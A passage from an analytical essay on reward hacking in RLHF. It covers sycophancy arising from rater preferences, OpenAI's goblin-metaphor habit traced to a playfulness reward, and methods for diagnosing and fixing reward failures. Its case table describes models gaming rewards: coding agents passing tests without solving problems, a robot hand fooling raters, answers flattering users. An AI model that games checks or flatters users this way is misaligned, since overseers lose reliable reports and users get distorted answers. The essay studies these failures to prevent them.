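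An extra reward of 1 is also a large bias, since under the Bradley–Terry model it means that raters prefer the agreeing reply in 73% of comparisons. The largest single-feature effect that Sharma and colleagues found, a preference of about 56% to 44%, corresponds to an extra reward of about 0.24. That would raise a 30% agreement rate to 35% with β = 1 and to 59% with β = 5. Even if the reward model accurately reflects a weak preference, that preference can have a large effect when training optimizes strongly enough for the reward.

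Because of the exponential, the average reward doesn't always determine whether agreement rises or falls. If agreeing replies still earn 1, while an excellent tenth of the corrections earn 3 and the rest earn 0, corrections average only 0.3. With β = 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 34%. With β = 1, the excellent corrections count for much more, and agreement falls to 29%. A developer who tested only gentle optimisation would wrongly conclude that stronger optimisation also increases agreement. If a few agreeing replies earned very high scores instead, agreement could fall under gentle optimisation and rise under stronger optimisation.

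### Where the extra reward comes from

For weak optimisation, the average reward is enough, and Shapira and colleagues trace it back to the raters. They consider every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one. If P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply, their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds over these pairs:

B = E[log(P / (1 − P))]

If the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences and the reward model fits them perfectly, replies that agree with the user have a higher average reward exactly when B is positive.

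The learned reward can favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose they favour the agreeing reply 60% to 40% in nine pairings out of ten, but reject it 99% to 1% in the tenth, perhaps because the advice is plainly dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet B is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. Counting how often raters side with the user can therefore give the wrong sign for B.

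Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why B might be positive. Raters may find a supportive reply more pleasant even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the mistake and prefer a reply that confirms it. Based on the second reason, they conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge replies to their own prompts, but they don't test this. Thumbs ratings on ChatGPT are an extreme case, since the user whose belief is at issue is nearly always the judge. The high figure for mistaken claims on Chatbot Arena also fits the conjecture. A proper test would have other people judge the same replies to the same prompts.

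Their experiments added a user's mistaken guess or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies instructed to support the user and 64 instructed to be accurate, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. On the rest, the correcting replies scored at least as high, so these reward models did not generally score agreement above correction.

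The difference in average score predicted whether optimisation would increase agreement. In best-of-N sampling, agreement increased with N on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and decreased where corrections had scored higher. Shapira and colleagues had measured the scores on replies from one model and ran this test on another, which makes the prediction more convincing. They acknowledge that the two instructions may have changed the style of the replies as well as their content, so some of the measured difference could come from a preference for style.

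The paper describes sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modelling. This follows from the theory's assumption that the reward model is fitted perfectly to unlimited data, so any bias it has must come from the raters. But the experiments used real reward models trained on limited data, and nobody collected human judgements on the same replies. If people would have preferred the corrections on some of those prompts, the reward models were at fault there. The covariance formula applies to any reward, whatever the source of its errors.

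### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. Whenever the user's belief is false, it subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of an agreeing reply:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the example with one extra point for agreement, m₁/m₀ is e and β is 1, so the penalty is 1 and the agreement rate stays at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies that don't agree more often than the starting model. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a version with a single penalty for all prompts.

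They haven't tested whether this smallest correction works better than a cruder one, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. The penalty requires a detector for agreement, including agreement implied by what a reply leaves out. Someone must also know that the user is wrong, or the penalty would apply to deserved agreement too. Knowing this is often the hardest part with the personal advice that people sought from ChatGPT. And since the detector becomes part of the reward, training can produce replies that flatter without triggering it.

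The correction also only preserves the starting rate, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that this rate is often already high. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

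Some of these scores were already so high that they could not rise much. SmolLM3, for example, sided with the user's stated opinion 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. OLMo 3's sycophancy score on the same benchmark rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that used no preference data. That increase was larger than any that preference training caused in the nine comparisons.

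None of these models trained on user clicks, so the results don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause in GPT-4o. They do suggest another possible cause, because OpenAI listed fresher data among its changes and a model can learn to agree from the examples it imitates. If GPT-4o already tended towards sycophancy, weakening the signal that restrained it could have let that tendency return even without strong pressure from user feedback. A run with the old weights and the new data would help separate these causes.

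### More preference data, or different data

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper by Quan Cheng (2026) that reports no experiments, is more pessimistic about learning from preferences. (He is not one of the Cheng and colleagues who ran the experiments on advice.) Cheng argues that "which is better?" depends on too many interacting qualities for any set of comparisons to capture, so models can easily learn agreement as a substitute. "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem", he writes. He proposes asking people what is wrong with a reply because, he says, they can check for factual errors and safety violations separately.

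He is right that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because B describes the raters' preferences and a larger sample only estimates it more precisely. But B changes when different people judge, or when the same people answer a different question. Community Alignment consists of positive preferences, and its annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply to mistaken moral claims. Sharma and colleagues got more truthful choices from an existing preference model by changing the request. Both results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem lies in the structure of the signal, though neither shows that preference data can remove sycophancy entirely.

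Asking for faults has a similar weakness. OpenAI's update already included a negative signal, the thumbs-down, but a user who resents a correction can click it as easily as one who has spotted an error. Rejections help against sycophancy only if the people giving them can recognise unwarranted agreement and object to it. Some of the methods that Cheng cites worked on mathematics, where a program can identify the wrong answers.

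Part of his evidence is also weaker than he suggests. He cites Sharma and colleagues to support his claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences. But they found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. Cheng concedes that helpfulness and tone may need positive preferences, and would keep them for those. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so his proposal would leave some of it in place.

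Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, look instead at raters' working conditions. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, such as after hours of reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. This bias would depend on the rater's state, not on whether the reply endorses anyone's belief. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and strain raises their preference for a validating reply by δ, the overall preference shifts by f·δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to the reward for validation.

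Averaging over more labels doesn't remove this shift, because it always points in the same direction. Shared working conditions also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. High agreement between such raters would be poor evidence that their labels are sound.

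This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has affected any preference dataset, and most published evidence on working conditions concerns content moderation. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires records of what each rater saw and when, which only developers and their contractors hold. Outsiders can check whether released models are especially validating in response to distress but close to normal on neutral questions, though a company might have designed its model to behave that way.

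The audit concerns paid raters, so it wouldn't have covered the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that OpenAI added in April 2025. But people who turn to ChatGPT during a quarrel or a crisis also judge its replies under strain. If strain changes what they approve of, the same arithmetic applies to their ratings. OpenAI could check for this by comparing the ratings users gave in distressing conversations with those they gave in others.

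## A reward for playful style that favoured goblins

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced another unwanted habit to one of its reward signals, and this time it described the comparison that had identified the signal. ChatGPT had begun to use goblins in its metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported seeing the word in almost every conversation, in phrases such as "legal goblins". The habit did far less harm than flattery, and it is easier to study because a program can count how often a word appears.

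OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not alarm the company at the time.

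A bigger rise in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4 prompted another analysis, which found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other responses.

The system prompt for Nerdy partly explains the goblin mentions. It told the model to be playful, to enjoy the strangeness of the world and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". People who pick a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy games more than others. But goblin mentions seemed to increase from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that its training for these personalities was making them more frequent.

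### Comparing rewards with and without the word

OpenAI had Codex, its coding agent, help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In outline, the calculation for each reward signal is

uplift = mean reward with the word − mean reward without it

A developer averages this over the tasks in each dataset. The signal that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets.

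Comparing outputs within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins and may also earn high rewards for other reasons. GRPO also makes a similar comparison during training.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the word made no difference, 16 or more of 21 independent datasets would come out positive about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI was searching through several signals, which makes a chance finding somewhat more likely, but chance is still a poor explanation. The missing size matters more, because the uplift could be tiny or large and still be positive in 76.2% of datasets.

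The comparison also doesn't show whether the word "goblin" or the writing around it raises the score. Suppose that, on one task, answers with the word average 0.80 and the others 0.65. The goblin answers may be wittier. To check, a developer can replace "goblin" with "nuisance" in those answers and score them again. If their average drops only to 0.78, the surrounding writing accounts for most of the gap, but if it drops to 0.66, the word accounts for nearly all of it.

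Researchers already test reward models with edits of this kind. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for biases with rewrites that raise or lower one attribute of an answer. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o inserts one suspect feature into the rejected answer of a pair while preserving its meaning and quality. OpenAI doesn't report having run such a test.

Goblins would have become more common whether the scorer favoured the word itself or the wit that came with it, because training reinforces whole outputs. Wang and colleagues saw features spread in a similar way when they happened to appear more often in good answers. But if wit earned the extra reward, correcting how the scorer rates the word would do little to fix the problem.

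### A vague criterion or a biased scorer

The audit identified the signal that favoured creatures, but not why. "Playful use of language" is a vague criterion, and a creature metaphor satisfies it. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins". A careful judge of playfulness might well prefer that to a plain sentence about ovens, in which case the goblins would be an approval failure.

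On the other hand, if outputs containing the same two words score higher across most datasets, that looks like scorer error. The criterion doesn't favour a goblin over an equally playful image of something else, so a judge applying it faithfully shouldn't either. If a learned scorer did, this was a reward-model failure.

Neither reading can be confirmed, because OpenAI doesn't say how it computed the reward. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't mention any. The scorer could have been a reward model trained on comparisons or a language model grading against a description of the personality. It could even have been a program that looked for whimsical words, which would make this a reward-code failure, though no published evidence suggests that.

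The repetition makes the failure harder to diagnose. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless and perhaps charming, but objects to how they accumulated. A judge who sees one answer at a time can't notice that the model made the same joke yesterday, so even a perfect scorer could have encouraged the habit by applying a criterion that doesn't cover variety between answers. The thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update had much the same limitation.

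*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a case that is easier to classify. Models trained directly on their own verification of their work inserted non-English tokens into stories. In one sample, a sentence about a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for" broke off into a string of stray symbols. No reading of a criterion for good stories favours such tokens, so the verifier was at fault.

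To settle the goblin case, OpenAI could write pairs of answers that differ only in one metaphor, which uses a creature in one version and an equally playful image in the other. Raters would choose the version that better fits the Nerdy instructions, and the original reward would score both versions. The raters would then read about twenty ordinary answers from the model and say whether the creatures bothered them.

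| Reward on matched pairs | Raters on matched pairs | Raters after many answers | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the creature | No preference | Bothered | Reward-model failure, if the scorer was learned |
| Prefers the creature | Prefer it equally | Bothered | Approval failure: the criterion ignores repetition |
| Prefers the creature | Prefer it, but less | Bothered | Some of each |
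| No preference | No preference | Bothered | The word accompanied other writing that earned the reward |

If the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale, the mixed result can be split into the raters' preference and the reward model's error. If raters choose the creature 55% of the time, their preference corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.2. If the reward model gives the creature a lead of 0.6, the other 0.4 is the model's error.

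If OpenAI trained the scorer on stored comparisons, it could also examine the labels directly. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a human preference benchmark, RewardBench2, for surface features that predict the label, without using a reward model. Apologetic refusals predicted the label in the safety questions with an odds ratio of 161, and markdown headers were a strong predictor in the factual questions. If a similar search showed that "goblin" already predicted the preferred answer in OpenAI's data, the bias would have come from the judgements. If the word was rare or neutral there, the scorer probably introduced the preference.

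### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but users also saw goblins in answers without it. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 10% with the prompt, for example, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.2% without it.

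The same network produces both kinds of answer, and the prompt is only extra text in its input. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not confine a change in behaviour to the prompt that accompanied it. The habit spread, but the reward stayed where OpenAI had put it, so the essay *the goblins are the paperclips* is wrong to say "The reward leaked". Checking that each reward applied only in its proper place would have found no fault.

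Inoculation prompting depends on the opposite happening, with a habit staying tied to the instruction used in training. One possible reason for the difference is that the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, not goblins, so it didn't fully account for what the model was learning.

The spread was much less even among ChatGPT's users. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

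| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Decrease |

These numbers don't contradict the training result, because they compare two released models across different prompts and users. They suggest that the habit spread mostly to styles that resembled Nerdy and was suppressed in the sober personalities. Quirky and Friendly may also have had their own rewards that favoured creatures, although the Nerdy signal stood out in the audit.

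*goblin mode 24 hours later*, an outside test apparently written before OpenAI's explanation appeared, found few goblins. It put short questions to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. When asked through the API, with no system prompt, for a favourite word beginning with g and ending with n, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers.

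The author took this as evidence against an effect of RLHF and leaned towards attributing the goblins to a state that coding personas sometimes bring out. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor and the habit OpenAI describes is one of playful style. A reader replied that GPT-5.5 brought up goblins every other turn in one thread when instructed to have a wry sense of humour. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the pattern across personalities better than the answers to the short questions do.

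### Goblins in the next model's training data

Later models could also pick up the tic without being rewarded for it. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI describes the resulting loop. The reward favours playful outputs, some of which contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common. Some of the outputs containing it then become fine-tuning data, and a model trained on them produces the tic more readily.

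A small advantage can grow quickly this way. Under a KL penalty, and with everything else equal, a reward lead of δ for a rare word multiplies its frequency by about e^(βδ), where β is the strength of optimisation, as in Shapira and colleagues' formula. With β = 5 and a hypothetical lead of 0.25, the word becomes about 3.5 times as frequent. If the next model starts from that frequency and trains on the same reward, the word becomes about 12 times as frequent as it was originally, and after a third round about 43 times. Fine-tuning alone would only pass the habit on, but it lets each round of reward training start from a higher frequency.

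When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses were excluded.

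GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Removing the reward couldn't reverse what the network had already learned or take the goblins out of its fine-tuning data.

The search shows that goblins were in the data, but not how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from that data. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 also trained on the Nerdy reward before the company removed it. Separating their effects would take training runs that leave out the reward, the creature examples, or both.

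### What the remedies changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March and credits this for a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins and gremlins. The drop makes sense even though the model hadn't changed, because if Nerdy's users had received average responses from the other personalities, mentions of "goblin" would have fallen by about 66%.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. It expects goblins to appear less often as a result but gives no measurements. The filter depends on developers knowing which words to look for, and it can also discard good examples, such as a fairy tale about a troll.

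Removing the whole signal was probably safer than penalising one word. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can redirect optimisation towards others, so a penalty for "goblin" might have led the model to mention raccoons more often. But OpenAI also lost whatever the signal had contributed to the model's playfulness. A developer who wanted to keep the signal could retrain the scorer on edited pairs. *RewardExplainer* did this with three reward models and improved their results on two tests of bias while largely preserving their general performance.

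GPT-5.5 was too far along for these changes. OpenAI employees noticed that it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction prohibits talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The line appears twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

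PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid" and doubts that OpenAI has addressed the root cause. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. But PC Gamer overlooks the changes to the reward and the data, which address the cause for later models. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can measure its effect by running the same tasks with and without it and counting mentions of creatures.

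## How to tell the three failures apart and which fixes follow

OpenAI could act on the goblins without knowing why its reward gave them high scores, because it was willing to discard the whole signal. A developer who wants to keep a reward has to find out which part of it is wrong. The table gives the diagnosis the evidence supports for each case.

| Case | Source of reward | Who or what erred | Type | Evidence for the type | Fix tried | Result |
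|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Game score | The scoring rule | Reward code | High scores without finishing the race | None reported | – |
| Robot hand | Reward model trained on video comparisons | Human raters | Approval | Raters approved the false grasp | Lines that showed depth | Worked, according to OpenAI; no figures |
| Wrong drawer | Learned visual critic | The critic | Reward model | Scores hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named | Resetting the other drawers in the images | Wrong-drawer failures rose 1.9 points instead of 10.9 |
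| Coding exploits | Test suite | The grading program | Reward code | Programs passed without solving the problem | Closing the loopholes | Cheating stopped |
| Proxy and gold models | Small reward model | The proxy | Reward model | Gold score fell while proxy score rose | More comparisons; cautious ensembles | Less over-optimisation |
| Near-empty answers | Model judge with a reference answer | The judge | Reward model | It accepted blanks as correct | Training on truncated solutions | Errors almost disappeared |
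| Convincing wrong answers | Reward models; two simple tests | Hurried raters | Approval, perhaps with some reward-model error | New raters approved more wrong answers | Rewarding correctness, as a control | Approval of wrong answers rose much less |
| Medical rubrics: false credits | Weak verifier | The verifier | Reward model | A stronger panel rejected credits under the same rubric | Stronger verifier | Fewer false credits, but quality still fell |
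| Medical rubrics: bad trade-offs | Weighted sum of criteria | The rubric | Approval | Appropriateness improved when only the combining rule changed | Grouping the criteria | About a third of the loss recovered |
| GPT-4o flattery | Several signals, including user ratings | Probably users and the weighting | Probably approval, with a weighting error | Test users seemed to like the update | Restoring the old version | Ended the episode without testing a new reward |
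| Goblins | Undisclosed scorer for playful style | Unknown | Approval or reward model | Outputs with the words scored higher | Removing the signal and filtering data | No measurements published |

The most certain diagnoses come from experiments that held the outputs fixed and changed one thing about the scoring, such as the instruction to the robot critic or the grader of a rubric. The diagnoses for flattery and goblins remain uncertain because OpenAI has published no such comparison. Most of the fixes in the table helped, but researchers are more likely to publish fixes that work, so the table isn't a fair test of how often a correct diagnosis leads to a successful fix.

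### Three checks on a suspicious rise in reward

When a training reward rises suspiciously, a developer can run three checks on answers to the same prompts from before and after the rise. The top-scoring answers are the best place to look for exploits but a poor sample for measuring how common they are, because choosing answers by reward also selects those the scorer happened to overrate. The averages should come from a random sample.

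Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about repairing household appliances. A reward model predicts the probability that a rater would approve each answer, and a short program adds 0.1 if the answer links to a page of the manufacturer's manual. During training, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

The developer starts by inspecting the code that ran on the top-scoring answers and its inputs. This helps even when a neural network supplies most of the reward, because ordinary code decides what text the network receives. Chandna and colleagues found the missing passages in the reading experiment by inspecting its code. Here, the program accepts anything that looks like a manual link, and none of the links in the sample opens a real page. The share of answers with such a link has risen from 10% to 90%, so the bonus accounts for 0.08 of the rise in reward. Nobody at the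 company wants to reward dead links, so this is a reward-code failure.

Next, the original raters judge the answers with the same instructions and four-minute limit. Several raters judge each answer without knowing which version of the model wrote it. With more time or clearer instructions, their verdicts would no longer estimate what the reward model was trained to copy. For a rubric, careful graders instead apply every criterion as written. In the example, the raters approve 55% of the earlier answers and 70% of the later ones. The reward model's average rose from 0.59 to 0.81, so its overestimate grew from 0.04 to 0.11.

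Finally, experts judge the same answers without a rubric or a time limit. The company's repair technicians accept 50% of the earlier answers and 52% of the later ones.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Reward model alone | 0.59 | 0.81 | +0.22 |
| Original raters' approval | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Technicians' approval | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 |

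Each drop between consecutive rows in the last column measures one failure. The link program contributed 0.08 of the rise, the reward model 0.07 and the raters 0.13, which leaves 0.02 of real improvement. If the raters had approved only 57% of the later answers, the gap between them and the technicians would have stayed at 0.05. The company could then have left the rating task unchanged and worked on the reward model and the link program.

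The subtraction works because the predicted probability of approval and the approval rate are on the same scale. If the scales differ, the developer can compare rankings instead. The developer skips the second check for reward code that doesn't imitate anyone's judgement.

### What the checks cost and where they mislead

Expert time is the main expense. If raters and technicians disagree on 30% of answers, a sample of 200 from each stage gives the 0.13 a 95% margin of about ±0.10. Sampling 1,000 from each stage reduces the margin to about ±0.05 but, at 20 minutes per answer, would take technicians about 670 hours. The company can save some of that time by sending technicians most of the answers that raters approved and only a few of the others, then weighting the results to match the full sample.

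The original conditions can also be difficult to recreate. A rating contractor may have replaced its staff, and a paid rater can't reproduce the mood of a ChatGPT user who has just asked about a quarrel. The second check then measures a substitute for the original judgement, which makes it harder to tell a reward-model failure from an approval failure.

The expert reference is the weakest point. If the technicians share a mistaken belief with the raters, both will approve the same bad advice, and the third check won't detect it. Suppose 10% of the later answers, but none of the earlier ones, contain outdated safety advice that everyone accepts. The technicians' 52% should then be 42%, so the model became worse while the checks showed a small improvement. The errors that people missed in model-written summaries show that extra time alone doesn't remove this risk.

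Replacing the experts with several strong language models may not remove the problem either. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by a different team from CHERRL's, warn that models and their evaluators can converge on shared blind spots. A better safeguard is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, such as whether the appliance worked after the repair. The company can also plant known errors in some answers. If the technicians catch only 60 of 100, their approval rate is too high. Planted errors may, however, be easier to find than the ones a model learns to produce.

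### Fixes that match the fault and fixes that miss it

A developer fixes a reward-code failure by changing the program, for example by fixing a bug, replacing a bad rule or moving the grader out of the model's reach. The developer can test the change on stored outputs before training again. Those outputs should include good work, because a stricter rule can reject it, as the rule against moving other drawers did. Adding tests to a coding reward won't work if the model can edit the test file.

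The most direct fix for a reward-model failure is to have the original judges label outputs from the current model, especially those that exploit the reward model, and retrain the reward model on those labels. Repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time, according to research that Wang, Tian and colleagues review.

In experiments the survey describes, reward models that reason in writing before giving a score did better on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained language models on their scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the human comparisons themselves instead of using a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either, because it still has to extrapolate from a limited set of comparisons. The survey cites evidence that quality declines under DPO too when training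 goes too far.

Fixing an approval failure means changing what the judges see, know or have to decide. The robot's raters needed a better view, the readers of long passages probably needed more time, and some medical rubrics needed different criteria. A better verifier is not enough to make up for an incomplete rubric. If a rubric rewards ten facts and never penalises false or irrelevant additions, even a perfect verifier will score a padded answer with all ten above a short, accurate one with nine. That is probably one reason the stronger verifier prevented only part of the damage in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment.

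The order of repairs matters when several failures occur together. The appliance company can correct the link program at once. It should then improve the rating conditions before paying for new labels, because four-minute ratings would teach the reward model to approve the errors that raters miss. The company has to repeat the checks after each repair, because once dead links and the reward model's own errors no longer earn reward, answers that fool the raters become the main source of undeserved reward, and training will favour them more strongly.

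### The case for a single category

There are good reasons to treat all of this as one phenomenon. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition, and it takes no account of where a reward comes from. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions, one true and one a proxy that stands in for it. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

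J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from one policy to the other then raises one reward and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of any two lists.

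The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner would get more from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards assigns every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem and corrects a more hopeful companion result, under which a finite set of policies always allows some non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, provided a mild geometric condition holds. Language models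 usually sample words from learned probabilities, so the theorem about randomised policies seems more relevant to them.

The theorem is a reason to distrust every practical reward, whether it comes from people, a learned model or code. It doesn't mean that training will reach the bad policies, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. It also doesn't help developers choose a fix, because a reward is still hackable after almost any improvement.

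A later definition is less strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and it also covers both learned and hand-written rewards. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking occurs when the policy that is best for the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward r:

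J_r(π*_proxy) < J_r(π_ref)

If 0.90 were the highest reward the appliance model could reach, its behavior would not count as hacking under this definition, because the technicians' approval rose from 50% to 52%. Yet 0.28 of the 0.30 rise in reward was undeserved. The definition is a sensible test of whether training did net harm, but a developer who relied on it alone would miss all three faults.

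Wang, Tian and colleagues propose a common cause, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many features of an answer, z, and an evaluator reduces them to a single score, e = C(z). Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. Strong optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce, and the model and evaluator may adapt to each other in ways that keep the evaluator from telling such answers apart. Their survey applies this account to human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards.

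Compression is a good description of a rubric that leaves out brevity. It explains less about the near-empty answers, where the judge only had to say yes or no and got it wrong. The survey counts a model's limited capacity as a cause of compression, so the hypothesis can cover this case, but then "compression" includes almost any scoring error.

The survey's gap between true and proxy reward is the total error R_train − R*, apart from its sign. Splitting that total helps because the same total error can call for different repairs. Skalse and colleagues describe the robot hand as tricking the reward model, which suggests retraining the reward model. The survey groups "camera-angle hacks" with rewritten tests as attacks on the environment, which suggests restricting what the robot can interfere with. The useful repair was to help the raters see depth, which follows directly from diagnosing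 an approval failure.

A developer can withdraw a harmful model, stop training earlier or strengthen a KL penalty without knowing which of the three failures occurred. The type of failure also matters little when a trustworthy measure of quality already exists. The categories can also overlap. The two-test programming reward fit two of them, and using the full test suite would have fixed it under either diagnosis. Skalse and colleagues likewise call an older division between tampering with a reward and gaming it "somewhat imprecise".

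The survey doesn't recommend one detection method for everything. It notes that a bias towards length shows up in a reward model's internal representations, while finding tampered tests requires a record of what the model did.

### Sorting failures by the direction of the scores

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) also finds the term "reward hacking" too coarse, but divides the failures by how scores change between two checkpoints. The change counts as reward hacking if the learned reward rises while an outside judge's score falls, optimisation collapse if both fall, and proxy under-alignment if the reward falls while the judge's score rises. A separate label, evaluator gaming, applies when two outside judges' scores move in opposite directions.

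Abahana tested this on models about the size of GPT-2, with a Claude model and an OpenAI model as judges rating helpfulness from 1 to 10. The analysis covers 1,920 changes in answers to 64 prompts. In one case, the reward rose after an answer about tax software began recommending invented products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax", while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4. In 3 of 12 training settings, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but not in the checkpoint averages, which is a good reason to keep the scores for each prompt.

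The counts are less convincing. Reward hacking was most common in training without a KL penalty, at 37 of 256 changes. The reward and the main judge's score both moved in 120 of the 256. If each had gone up or down at random, about 30 of those 120 would have counted as reward hacking. Each judge rated an answer only once, so noise in the ratings could explain many of the 37. Abahana also tried subtracting a measure of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward. This lowered the share from 14.5% to about 11%, but the confidence intervals for the reduction include zero.

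The direction of the scores doesn't identify the cause, either. A rising reward and a falling judge's score could mean that the reward model learned its raters' judgments badly, or that it learned them well and the raters were wrong. If the outside judge scores flattery as highly as the raters do, a model that learns to flatter will count as stable alignment. "Evaluator gaming" is a misleading name for disagreement between judges in this experiment, because the model never trained on either judge's score.

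The taxonomy works better as a way to choose prompts for the three checks. Abahana's early-warning model, which used only measurements from before a change, caught 79% of the later reward-hacking cases in one test. Only about one warning in six was correct, and the test included prompts the model had already seen. The warnings are accurate enough to decide which answers people should read first.

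### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

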